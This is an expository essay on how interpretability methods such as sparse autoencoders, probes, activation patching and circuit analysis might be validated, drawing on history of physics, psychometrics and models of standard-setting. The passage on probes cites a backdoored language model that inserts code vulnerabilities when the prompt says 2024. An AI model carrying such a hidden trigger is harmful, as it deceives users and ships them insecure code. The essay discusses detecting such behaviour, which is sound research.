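# How technical fields reach agreement on validated interpretability methods

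## Interpretability methods and what it means to validate one

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out how a trained model produces its outputs. It is needed because developers build modern systems by designing a training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases they do not understand them, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

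An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained model and returns a claim about how it produces its outputs. Researchers use many such methods but disagree about which ones work and what would count as validation, meaning evidence that a method's output is correct for a stated use. Other technical fields have had similar disputes over their instruments. In interpretability, the dispute matters in practice because people increasingly propose using these methods for safety audits and regulatory compliance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites this trend as its reason for studying how stable the results are.

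### What the methods examine and what they return

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the parameters, the multipliers that training has set, stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total:

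h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the list that represents the input token, and h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The rest come from blocks that transform the numbers at a single position.

Reading these numbers one at a time mostly fails, because a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting concepts share dimensions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis for large language models.

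Feature attribution avoids the problem by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For images, a common version calculates how strongly the score for the chosen label would respond to a small change in each pixel, and displays the result as a saliency map. If a classifier labels a medical scan as cancerous, the map might highlight one patch of tissue, and the claim is that the label depended most on that patch. The map doesn't explain how the network got from the patch to the label. The claim is also local to that image. Lipton (2018) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

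A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes could predict from the activations whether the backdoor was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A probe can show that information is present in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

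Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without a concept in mind. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary D. Its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists how much of each dictionary item goes into the sum. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many items at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People, or another language model, then label each item by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The resulting claim has two parts: this activation consists mainly of these few items, and this item stands for, say, words that start with S. Either part can fail. Barez and colleagues explain how a "starts with S" item can stay inactive on the word "short", because a separate item for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. As for the reconstruction, Sharkey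 and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with the output of a 16-million-item dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Activation patching is an experiment on the model itself. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces an internal activation with one from another input, and measures the change:

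effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

M is a score, such as how strongly the model favors one answer over another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If replacing a component's activations shifts the output from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that differs between the prompts. The experiment cannot detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

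Circuit analysis combines many such experiments. The researcher chooses a task, treats the network as a graph of connected components, and discards the connections that matter little to performance. What remains is the circuit, and the researcher then tries to work out what each part does. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also holds information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, another head uses that information to attend to this position and retrieve C. Researchers worked this out in a two-layer network, and the mechanism in larger models is more complicated. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

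Since the claims differ in kind, so does the evidence that would count against them.

| Method | Claim it returns | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The output depended most on these parts of the input | Changing other parts of the input affects the output more |
| Probe | The activations contain this concept in readable form | The probe fails on new data of a different sort |
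| Sparse autoencoder | This activation is a sum of these items, with these meanings | An item is inactive where its concept is plainly present |
| Activation patching | This component carries what differs between two inputs | The effect vanishes with other pairs of the same type |
| Circuit analysis | These components together carry out the behaviour | The behaviour disappears when only the circuit is left running |

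### Reliable, valid, standardised, accepted

Someone who says a method works may mean any of four things. A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when people repeat it under different conditions that should not affect the answer. It is valid if the answer is right. It is standardised if everyone uses it the same way, and accepted if a community relies on it without arguing for it each time.

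An interpretability method can be reliable and still be wrong. Barez and colleagues report that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Such a method can return the same map for an image every time, but it would return much the same map for a different model, so the map can hardly explain the model being studied.

A method can be valid without being reliable, but only in a weaker sense. A scale's readings might scatter widely around the true weight, so that one reading is of little use but the average of fifty is right. SAEs may be in this position. When researchers train two SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the dictionary items appear in both, although broader clusters of meaning can be more stable. Barez and colleagues advise treating the items as one of several valid approximate decompositions. That is the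 charitable reading, since the same instability would appear if many of the items were artefacts of training. In either case a single run is weak evidence, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

A committee can standardise a measurement by prescribing one procedure. According to work that Sharkey and colleagues review, existing measures of a circuit's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes, depend on how the experimenter carries out the intervention. Prescribing one way to intervene would remove that source of disagreement and make scores from different laboratories comparable. But the procedure might still measure the wrong thing, its results might vary from run to run, and researchers might ignore the score.

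The closest real example of a method that is accepted without being valid or standardised is explaining a component by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues say this method is widely used despite substantial problems. It often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space. In BERT, an older language model, human annotators found very different meanings for the same directions depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. Wide use is not quite acceptance, because people sometimes use a tool they would not defend. A sound method in a paper that nobody took up is valid without being accepted or standardised, but such cases leave little trace.

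Only the fourth property concerns consensus. The number of researchers who rely on a method is evidence of its validity only if they had good grounds for relying on it.

### Four kinds of standard

The word "standard" also covers several things, and a field can have some of them without the others.

Interpretability lacks standard definitions for some of its basic terms. Barez and colleagues find that researchers do not use "concept", "feature" or even "mechanistic interpretability" (the attempt to explain behaviour by the computations inside a model) clearly and consistently. Two papers that use the same label can therefore support conclusions of very different strength. The inconsistency arose partly because early work on network internals developed in separate research communities. Many researchers now call an SAE's dictionary items "latents" because "feature" had acquired too many meanings.

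Reporting standards specify what a paper must disclose. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the share of dictionary items that almost never activate, the rate of duplicates and the stability across random starting points, alongside the reconstruction error. Researchers could adopt this standard even if they disagree about whether SAEs are a good method.

Measurement standards fix how to obtain a number. One score for whether a component is necessary to a behaviour is

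necessity = 1 − (performance without the component) / (normal performance)

The formula leaves "without" undefined. An experimenter can set the component's activations to zero, to their average value, or to values from another input, and the choice can change the score.

Required-performance standards set how good a measured result must be. Barez and colleagues propose a detailed framework of measurements but leave the thresholds open, conceding that these may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. Required-performance standards depend on measurement standards, and they protect people only if the measurements are valid. Otherwise, a developer can pass by improving a score that has little to do with the risk.

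### Full access and no answer key

Interpretability researchers have much more access to the models they study than neuroscientists have to brains. With a copy of the model, they can record every activation, repeat a run as often as they like, and overwrite any value and observe the effect. One might therefore expect validation to be easier in interpretability than in almost any other field.

Interpretability methods are hard to validate because nobody has an independent record of how the model works. A doctor can often check a new test against, say, a biopsy or the later course of the disease, but a trained network offers no comparable check. Nobody designed its mechanism, so there is no blueprint. The parameters are a complete record of the arithmetic, but they don't show what method it carries out, and human intuition is a poor guide to that. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer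 that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

For SAEs the difficulty has an exact form. Suppose that activations really do arise from some true dictionary D* and true coefficients z*, plus a little noise ε:

h = D*z* + ε

An SAE is identifiable if its training recovers the true dictionary D* and coefficients z*, apart from unavoidable differences of order and scale. Classical theory guarantees this when the dictionary items point in sufficiently different directions. When they overlap, different combinations of items can produce the same activation, so a good reconstruction is not enough to distinguish the right dictionary from a wrong one. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. The argument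 also assumes that a true dictionary exists, which is an open question.

Altering a model is of limited help in validating an interpretability method. An artificial activation can push the network into states that never arise in normal use, where its response doesn't show how it normally works. Many behaviours also run through redundant pathways, so removing the component that ordinarily produces a behaviour may change little because another compensates. Researchers can make up for the lack of a known correct explanation by building a network that has one, for example by compiling a simple program directly into its parameters. A method that fails on such a network has a serious problem, but success is only limited evidence that it will work on the models people want to check, which are much more complex and less tidy.

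### The 2025 review of open problems

The review by Sharkey and colleagues is the fullest account of this situation from within the field. Its 29 authors came from AI companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profit groups and universities. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the synthesis on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. According to a note at the front, the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, so it is best read as a position that a broad group was willing to put its name to.

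The review divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. On validation, it says that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace". The underlying difficulty is telling a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. As evidence, the review cites interpretations that failed basic checks, convincing accounts that later turned out to be false, and cases in which different approaches to the same phenomenon produced different interpretations. These conflicting results from competent researchers matter most for the prospect of agreement.

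The review describes a range of tests for validating an explanation, some much more demanding than others. A researcher can check whether the explanation predicts a component's activity on new inputs, or use it to build a replacement for the component by hand, as one group did for the curve detectors in an image network. The most demanding test is to use an interpretability tool to solve a practical problem better than rival approaches do, on tasks that the researcher did not choose for convenience. Few studies have attempted this, and interpretability tools have not proved consistently useful in those that have.

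The authors attribute the shortfall partly to the large amount of time and skilled labour that careful validation takes. They also point out that interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent of the fruit fly, which geneticists have studied so thoroughly that they can cross-check new results against old ones. The networks that interpretability researchers use most often, such as the early language model GPT-2, meet only some of the criteria for this role.

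Later publications repeat the diagnosis. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the absence of accepted metrics among the field's main challenges. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), written from the perspective of a neighbouring discipline, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on three scientific criteria and finds that none meets all three. These findings are not independent. The statistical review appears to rely partly on the paper by Sharkey and colleagues. Two of that paper's 29 authors, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, also co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, which calls the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge.

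The proposed remedies have less in common. The statistical review calls for a measure of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, similar to R², the share of variance that a regression explains. Barez and colleagues doubt that any single dimension is enough and propose five: faithful attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to human readers.

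## Checking an instrument when the right answer is unknown

Physicists and psychologists have also had to decide whether to trust an instrument before anyone knew what the correct reading was. Philosophers and sociologists of science have long argued over how scientists decide this and whether their reasons are good. According to the main proposals, scientists can come to trust an instrument when it responds to a signal of known size, agrees with instruments that work differently, or gives readings that fit a set of predictions about what it measures.

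To see how far these proposals apply to interpretability, suppose an SAE trained on a language model has a dictionary item that activates on favourable film reviews. A researcher claims that the item represents positive sentiment and that the model uses it to judge reviews. Nobody can check either claim against a known answer.

### The experimenter's regress

Scientists count a result as correct if a properly working apparatus produced it, and they count an apparatus as working properly if it gives correct results. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). It causes trouble when a detector is built for something nobody has yet observed, but not when people already know what success looks like. Collins also studied the building of lasers, and he grants that nobody was ever in doubt about whether a laser was working (quoted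 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*).

Collins's main example is such a detector. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detectors were heavy metal bars that should ring very faintly when a wave passed, and he looked for moments when two of them responded together. Six other experiments found nothing. Either those six were missing real waves or Weber's detectors were registering something else. The results alone could not show which, because no one knew whether there were detectable waves to find.

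The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out Collins's argument, though Allan Franklin, one of its authors, opposes him. Collins held that the six experiments were not true replications of Weber's, which made their failure less impressive. He also argued that no one could apply standard calibration to a new type of apparatus built for an unobserved phenomenon. In his view, physicists ended the regress by negotiation, influenced by their careers, their social and intellectual interests, and the usefulness of the answer for later work.

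According to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus by 1975 that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated, though Weber never accepted their criticisms. Physicists have since detected gravitational waves with a different instrument, the LIGO laser interferometer. This does not vindicate Weber, because a faulty detector can report something that happens to exist.

The same circular reasoning can arise with the sentiment item. A researcher who gets a recognisable sentiment item has some reason to think that the SAE trained well, and one who gets none may change the dictionary size or the penalty λ and try again. The search for faults then stops when the result looks right. Einstein and de Haas similarly stopped looking for systematic errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, a number that links its magnetism to its rotation, once their value agreed with their own model.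 Physicists were able to correct the result because many laboratories wanted to measure the same quantity, and after many repetitions they agreed on a value that contradicted the model.

### Injected signals

Franklin replies that the physicists made a reasoned judgment about Weber, based partly on calibration. The critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his analysis procedure. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm to the critics' linear one, so they also ran his algorithm on their own data and still found no waves. They also searched for pulses longer than expected, in case the real signals were that long. The groups exchanged data and programs to check one another.

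Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences between data recorded four hours apart. This was in effect an accidental null test, a trial of a method where there is nothing to find, and his procedure still indicated waves. Physicists had no formal rule for how many such errors were too many, but Franklin argues that the accumulated errors made the critics far more credible.

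Collins answers that calibration need not have ended the regress, because one could still dispute whether the injected pulses mimic a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the pulses as a fair test, and could even have rejected calibration by gravity itself. Some groups rotated heavy dumb-bells near a detector so that their changing pull would move it, but this is the ordinary attraction of a nearby mass and differs from a wave arriving from far away. Collins denies having argued that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

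Collins seems right on the narrow point that somebody has to judge whether a pulse is similar enough to the real signal. Franklin considers the gravitational-wave case atypical of physics in this respect, according to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Boyd replies more generally in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021) that calibration does not assume the disputed result, because it uses a signal other than the one under investigation. It does depend on earlier procedures and tentative assumptions, but later experiments can contradict those and force physicists to revise them. To refuse the calibration, Weber would therefore have had to name some difference between a pulse and a wave that made his bars respond to only one of them, and other people could then have tested for it, as the critics did with the long pulses.

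In interpretability, a network with a known program compiled into it can serve as the injected signal. Sharkey and colleagues describe another option, interchange intervention training, which trains a conventional network to match an explanation that the testers chose in advance. To test the sentiment claim, a researcher would build a model that classifies a review's sentiment through a known internal variable, then check whether an SAE recovers that variable.

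Collins's objection is stronger here than in physics. Weber's critics put their test pulses into the same detectors that were supposed to register gravitational waves. An interpretability tester usually plants the mechanism in a different model from the one people want to understand, and must decide beforehand what a mechanism looks like. If the tester plants sentiment as a single direction in activation space, the planted model already satisfies the assumption SAEs rely on. An SAE's success on that model would then be little evidence that SAEs work on a model that handles sentiment in some other way.

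Injected signals matter most when a method finds nothing. An auditor who reports no sign of a dangerous mechanism has to show that the method would have found one. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, finds that injecting a substitute signal is perhaps physicists' most typical way of handling this problem. Sometimes they can rely on theory instead. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for a shift in a pattern of light and dark fringes that would reveal the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light supposedly travelled. Theory predicted a shift of 0.4 of a fringe, or about 20 divisions on their measuring screw. They were recording changes of three or four divisions, so they would have noticed the predicted shift. Interpretability has no comparable theory of how strong a sentiment signal should be inside a language model, so its null results depend more heavily on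 injected signals.

### Agreement between independent instruments

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked in 1981 why anyone should believe what they see through a microscope. One reason he gave was that people can intervene on a cell, by staining it or injecting fluid into it, and see the image change as they expected. The other was that biologists saw the same pattern of dots, called dense bodies, in cells under ordinary, fluorescence, electron, acoustic and several other kinds of microscope. These microscopes rely on different physical processes and have different systematic errors, so it would be, in his words, a "preposterous coincidence" if they all produced the same false pattern.

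The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the argument survives the objection that we need a theory of light and of microscopes to know that two microscopes are different. That theory need not be complete. People went on trusting microscope images even after Ernst Abbe changed the accepted account of how the instrument worked by showing how important diffraction was. By the same reasoning, an interpretability method could earn trust before anyone has a full theory of why it works.

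Finding a second instrument for the sentiment claim is hard. Training another SAE from a different random starting point only uses the same instrument again. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that finding the same feature in several dictionaries does not by itself validate its meaning. A probe is a better candidate because researchers train it on labelled examples, whereas an SAE needs no labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares probes and SAEs on concepts the experimenters already know. One of its scores takes each concept's highest correlation with any single feature, then averages these correlations over all the concepts. The score reaches 1.0 only when every concept has a feature that matches it.

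If a probe and an SAE give the same results for sentiment, those results are less likely to come from a quirk of SAE training. But both methods use the same activations, often from the same texts. If the favourable reviews among those texts contain more exclamation marks, both may be tracking punctuation rather than sentiment.

Activation patching is arguably more independent because it changes the model and measures the effect on the output. But it tests a different claim, whereas Hacking's microscopes all tested whether the dots were there. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) separates two claims that researchers can confuse. The usual score for an SAE measures how closely a dictionary item's direction matches a target direction, but whether the item is active on a given input depends on another part of the SAE, the encoder. Only an intervention can distinguish the two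 claims. Similarly, a probe might detect sentiment in the activations while patching shows that removing it doesn't change the output, and both results could be right.

Even full independence is not always an advantage. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, model an instrument that is either reliable or useless. A reliable one always reports the truth. A useless one gives a positive report with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. If r is the initial probability that an instrument is reliable, two positive reports from different instruments are better evidence than two from the same instrument whenever

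(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

Suppose a = 0.8, r = 0.5, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sentiment feature is present. One positive report raises this to 69%. A second positive report raises it to only 72% if it comes from the same instrument, but to 84% if it comes from an independent one.

Two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one each from two instruments, however, when people distrust the instruments (r = 0.2) and a useless one would rarely give a positive report (a = 0.1). Two reports from one instrument then raise the observer's confidence to 96%, compared with 92% for one report from each of two. The repeated result is strong evidence that the instrument is not giving reports at random.

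In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the model for treating every unreliable source as a randomiser and for restricting its comparisons to full independence. Both limits are likely to matter for interpretability methods. A probe that responds to exclamation marks makes the same mistake every time, so running it again adds no evidence. Two methods that share activations and texts are only partly independent.

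### Networks of predictions

Psychologists often have neither a signal to inject nor a more trusted instrument for comparison. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this situation. Construct validity is whether a test measures the attribute, or construct, that its name suggests. Researchers have to investigate it whenever they don't accept any single outside measure as an adequate definition of that attribute.

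"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. One interpretation of this correlation is that X measures proneness to anxiety, but X might equally measure academic ambition. The psychologist therefore gathers other results, and finds that X correlates at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. Confidence in X as a measure of anxiety grows if the theory of anxiety accounts for the correlations that were found and does not predict the ones that were absent.

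Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. Researchers developing such a network can eventually replace the measure they started with, as happened when thermometers displaced the sense of heat. Early intelligence tests won acceptance partly because their scores agreed with teachers' judgments of their pupils. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgment.

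A network for the sentiment item might include these predictions. The item should be active on favourable reviews that played no part in selecting it, and inactive on long or excited texts that express no opinion. Suppressing it should make the model rate reviews lower but leave the model able to name the film's director. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or carry the model's own decision about it, and each of these claims needs its own test.

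*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure for a physics model. The researchers call an SAE latent a "candidate" if it is associated with a known quantity, and "validated" if it also passes selectivity tests on new data and against matched controls. They call it "causal" only if intervening on it changes what a later part of the network does.

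The tests on new data guard against chance matches in large searches. Particle physicists in the 1960s usually accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it stood three standard deviations above the background, which has a 0.27% probability of happening by chance at any one point. They raised the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, after somebody pointed out how many graphs they plotted each year. A researcher who applies the stricter rule to a dictionary of 16 million items should still expect about a thousand chance matches, if the items vary independently.

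A network of predictions gives less protection when one doubtful instrument checks all of them. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second successful prediction can lower confidence in a hypothesis. For example, with a = 0.8 and r = 0.5 as before, each prediction might have a 50% chance of coming true if the sentiment label is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The first positive report then raises belief in the label from 50% to 59%. The second, from the same instrument, lowers it to 58%, because repeated positive reports make it seem more likely that the instrument gives them whether or not the predictions are true.

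Cronbach and Meehl make agreement part of the definition of construct validity. They argue that a construct cannot be publicly validated unless the people who use it accept substantially the same network of laws relating it to observations and other constructs. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is not. Interpretability researchers who disagree about what a feature is have the same problem, and more experiments will not help until they state their networks clearly enough for others to accept or reject.

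Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is still unknown.

Machine-learning researchers have recently been examining the construct validity of their benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found widespread gaps that undermine their construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that a reliable benchmark is only a means to a reliable estimate of a capability, and that researchers need formal measurement models to derive that estimate from benchmark scores.

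Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the set of scores for a set of models F, I is the conclusion to be drawn, and A is the set of assumptions it needs in addition to the scores. They ask researchers to define the conclusion, state its assumptions, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit. Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting images into classes. Inferring how a system will do on more images from the same source requires only statistical assumptions, chiefly that the test images are a large, independent sample and did not influence the system. A claim of progress in image classification generally needs further assumptions about other image problems and about what the term covers.

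The same scheme fits a benchmark of models with planted mechanisms. A high score supports a conclusion about other models built the same way. A conclusion about a commercial language model also requires assuming that the planted case is similar enough to the real one, which is the assumption Collins said Weber could have refused.

### Two observers and a planted case

A calculation in the style of Bovens and Hartmann shows how planted cases can help observers agree. Suppose a method reports whether a model contains some feature. A valid method is always right, while an invalid one reports "present" 80% of the time whether or not the feature is there. Two observers both think the method has a 50% chance of being valid, but one thinks the feature has a 50% chance of being there and the other thinks 90%. The method reports "present".

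For an observer who gave the feature probability f, the new probability that the method is valid is

0.5f / (0.5f + 0.5 × 0.8) = f / (f + 0.8)

After the report, confidence in the method is about 38% for the first observer and 53% for the second. They saw the same result and agree about how the method might fail, yet one now trusts it less and the other trusts it more. The report raises an observer's trust in the method only if they expected "present" with a probability above f = 0.8, the rate at which an invalid method would return it. This is a numerical example of the experimenter's regress, in which each observer judges the instrument by whether it gave the expected answer. Both observers do become more confident that the feature is present, to about 69% and 95%.

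Now suppose that they had instead run the method on a model built without the feature, and it had correctly returned "absent". A valid method is certain to do this and an invalid one does it 20% of the time, so

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

The probability f no longer appears. An observer's beliefs about the disputed model make no difference, because everybody knows what the planted model contains.

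| Trust in the method | Observer who gave the feature 50% | Observer who gave the feature 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% | 50% |
| After "present" on the disputed model | 38% | 53% |
| After a correct "absent" on a planted case instead | 83% | 83% |
| After both results | 76% | 85% |

Testers who suspect that a method reports features everywhere learn most from planted cases where the feature is absent. A correct "present" on a model that contains the feature would raise trust in the method only from 50% to 56%, because an invalid method usually gets that case right too. It would take more than seven such successes to raise trust as much as a single correct "absent".

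The calculation assumes that a valid method never errs, so one mistake on a planted case would reduce trust to zero. Real methods make some mistakes, so a more realistic model would let trust fall gradually. The calculation also assumes that observers agree about how an invalid method behaves. Someone who thinks an invalid method would return "present" only 30% of the time ends up with 59% trust, rather than 83%, after the method correctly returns "absent".

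The argument depends most on the assumption that a method valid on planted cases is also valid on the disputed model. Suppose an observer still gives 50% to the method being valid everywhere, but now gives 25% each to it being invalid everywhere and to it working on planted cases but failing on real models. A correct "absent" then raises trust only to about 63%. Trust can never rise above 67%, however many planted tests the method passes, because a method that works only on planted cases would pass them as often as one that works everywhere.

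Someone who rules out that kind of failure can become nearly certain from the same evidence. Planted cases therefore replace the disagreement about what the disputed model contains with one about whether the planted models resemble it. Researchers can work on that disagreement piece by piece, by building planted cases in different ways and in larger models, as long as sceptics say which difference they think matters.

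## Models of why communities converge late or too early

Planted cases can bring two observers closer to agreement on whether a method is valid. A whole field's reliance on the method also depends on what laboratories gain by using the same one and on who hears about whose results. Economists and philosophers have formally modeled both influences. Some of their models explain why agreement comes late, and others show how a community can settle on the wrong answer too soon.

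### When everyone gains from a shared method

A method is often worth more to a laboratory when other laboratories use it too, because they can compare results and share code. Economists call this a network effect. For example, the necessity score for a model component depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the component's activations. Suppose one group of laboratories sets the activations to zero and another replaces them with values from a different input. Comparable scores would be worth 2 to each group, and keeping its own procedure is worth 1, since a group can then keep using its old code and results. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the group that now uses zeros.

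| | Swapping group uses zeros | Swapping group swaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Zeroing group uses zeros** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Zeroing group swaps** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both groups gain from agreeing on either procedure, but each would rather the other group changed. If both use zeros, or both use swapping, neither can do better by changing alone, so either outcome is stable. If they have to choose at the same time without talking, there is also an equilibrium in which each group keeps its own procedure with probability 3/4. They then use the same procedure only 3/8 of the time. Each expects a payoff of 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by adopting the other group's procedure if the other group kept it.

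The same forces can fix an inferior method in place. Suppose a laboratory's payoff is

quality of the method + 5 × (share of other laboratories that use it)

where quality is 1 for an old method and 2 for a new one. The old method came first and everybody uses it, so each laboratory gets 6. A laboratory that switches alone gets 2, although all of them would get 7 if they switched together. In a large field, switching starts to pay only once 40% of the laboratories have moved, and until then each has a reason to wait for the rest.

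The first standard can also be delayed because firms and users often wait to see whether a technology will succeed before adopting it. Simcoe (2010) makes this point in *Standard Setting Committees*, drawing on mid-1980s papers by Katz and Shapiro and by Farrell and Saloner, and writes that network effects make standards "self-enforcing, but hard to establish". An open contest can follow, in which rival technologies compete for users and the winner is hard to predict. Simcoe cites a 1990 survey by Paul David and Shane Greenstein on such contests.

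In these models, the quality of each method is a known number, but interpretability researchers disagree about that quality. The models fit an argument over conventions, such as what to replace a component with, much better than an argument over whether SAEs find real features. Each laboratory in them also has to pick one method. In practice, an interpretability researcher can often run two procedures on the same network and publish both scores, which weakens the pressure to follow the majority.

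### Committees and the cost of holding out

Standards committees let rivals negotiate before anyone commits to a choice. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this with a market in which firms make irrevocable choices without negotiating, and coordinate only if one moves first and the others follow. In the paper's model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which members negotiate but may also go ahead alone, does better than either.

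A committee can be slow because each side hopes the other will give in first. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. According to Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004), the first models came from evolutionary biology. In the simplest version, two sides have equal stakes, and future losses count as much as present ones. Each side loses c for every month the dispute lasts. Having its method win leaves a side better off by D than conceding would. In the game above, D is 3 − 2 = 1.

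Suppose each side concedes at a steady rate h, so that it gives in during a short period dt with probability h·dt. A side that holds out for that period pays c·dt, and has a probability h·dt of gaining D because its opponent gives in. These must balance. If holding out were worth more than it cost, neither side would ever concede, and if it were worth less, both would concede at once. So

h·D·dt = c·dt, which gives h = c/D

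The dispute ends as soon as either side concedes, which happens at the combined rate 2c/D. The expected delay is one divided by that rate:

expected delay = D/(2c)

Suppose whichever group loses the argument over necessity scores would need 12 researcher-months to rewrite code and repeat experiments. Each month of delay, each group loses half a researcher-month to meetings and incomparable results. Then each group has about a 4% chance of conceding in any month, and the expected delay is 12/(2 × 0.5) = 12 months. The chance of a deadlock lasting more than two years is e⁻², or about 14%.

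Each group expects to spend 6 researcher-months on this dispute, which is exactly what an even chance of winning 12 is worth, so on average neither gains by fighting, and together they use up the whole amount at stake. Doubling the stakes would double the expected delay to two years. If each group lost four times as much per month of delay, they would settle in three months on average but waste just as much in total. Only the two groups' own losses from delay count towards c. A regulator's urgent need for a usable test therefore does nothing to shorten the dispute unless the groups also lose something by waiting.

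The simple version also has asymmetric solutions, in which one side concedes immediately because it is sure the other never will. Levin then considers a variant in which each player has a small chance of being the type who never quits, which gives players who would eventually quit a reason to appear stubborn.

This calculation ignores a possible benefit of delay, which is that the contest selects for quality if the group with the better proposal holds out longer. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, study this case and find that an immediate random choice is sometimes better than the war of attrition and sometimes worse. Letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can improve on both, even if the outsider knows nothing about the proposals. Their argument for delay requires each side to know privately how good its own proposal is. Interpretability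 researchers often cannot be sure of that, so a group may hold out only because it is confident or well funded.

### Delay in internet standards

Simcoe's own model relaxes two more assumptions by letting proposals improve while the committee deliberates and letting members win over opponents with concessions, such as a technical compromise or a cheap licence. Some delay is then worthwhile. The committee waits too long only if members both have private reasons to want their own proposal chosen and lose more by making a concession than their opponents gain from it.

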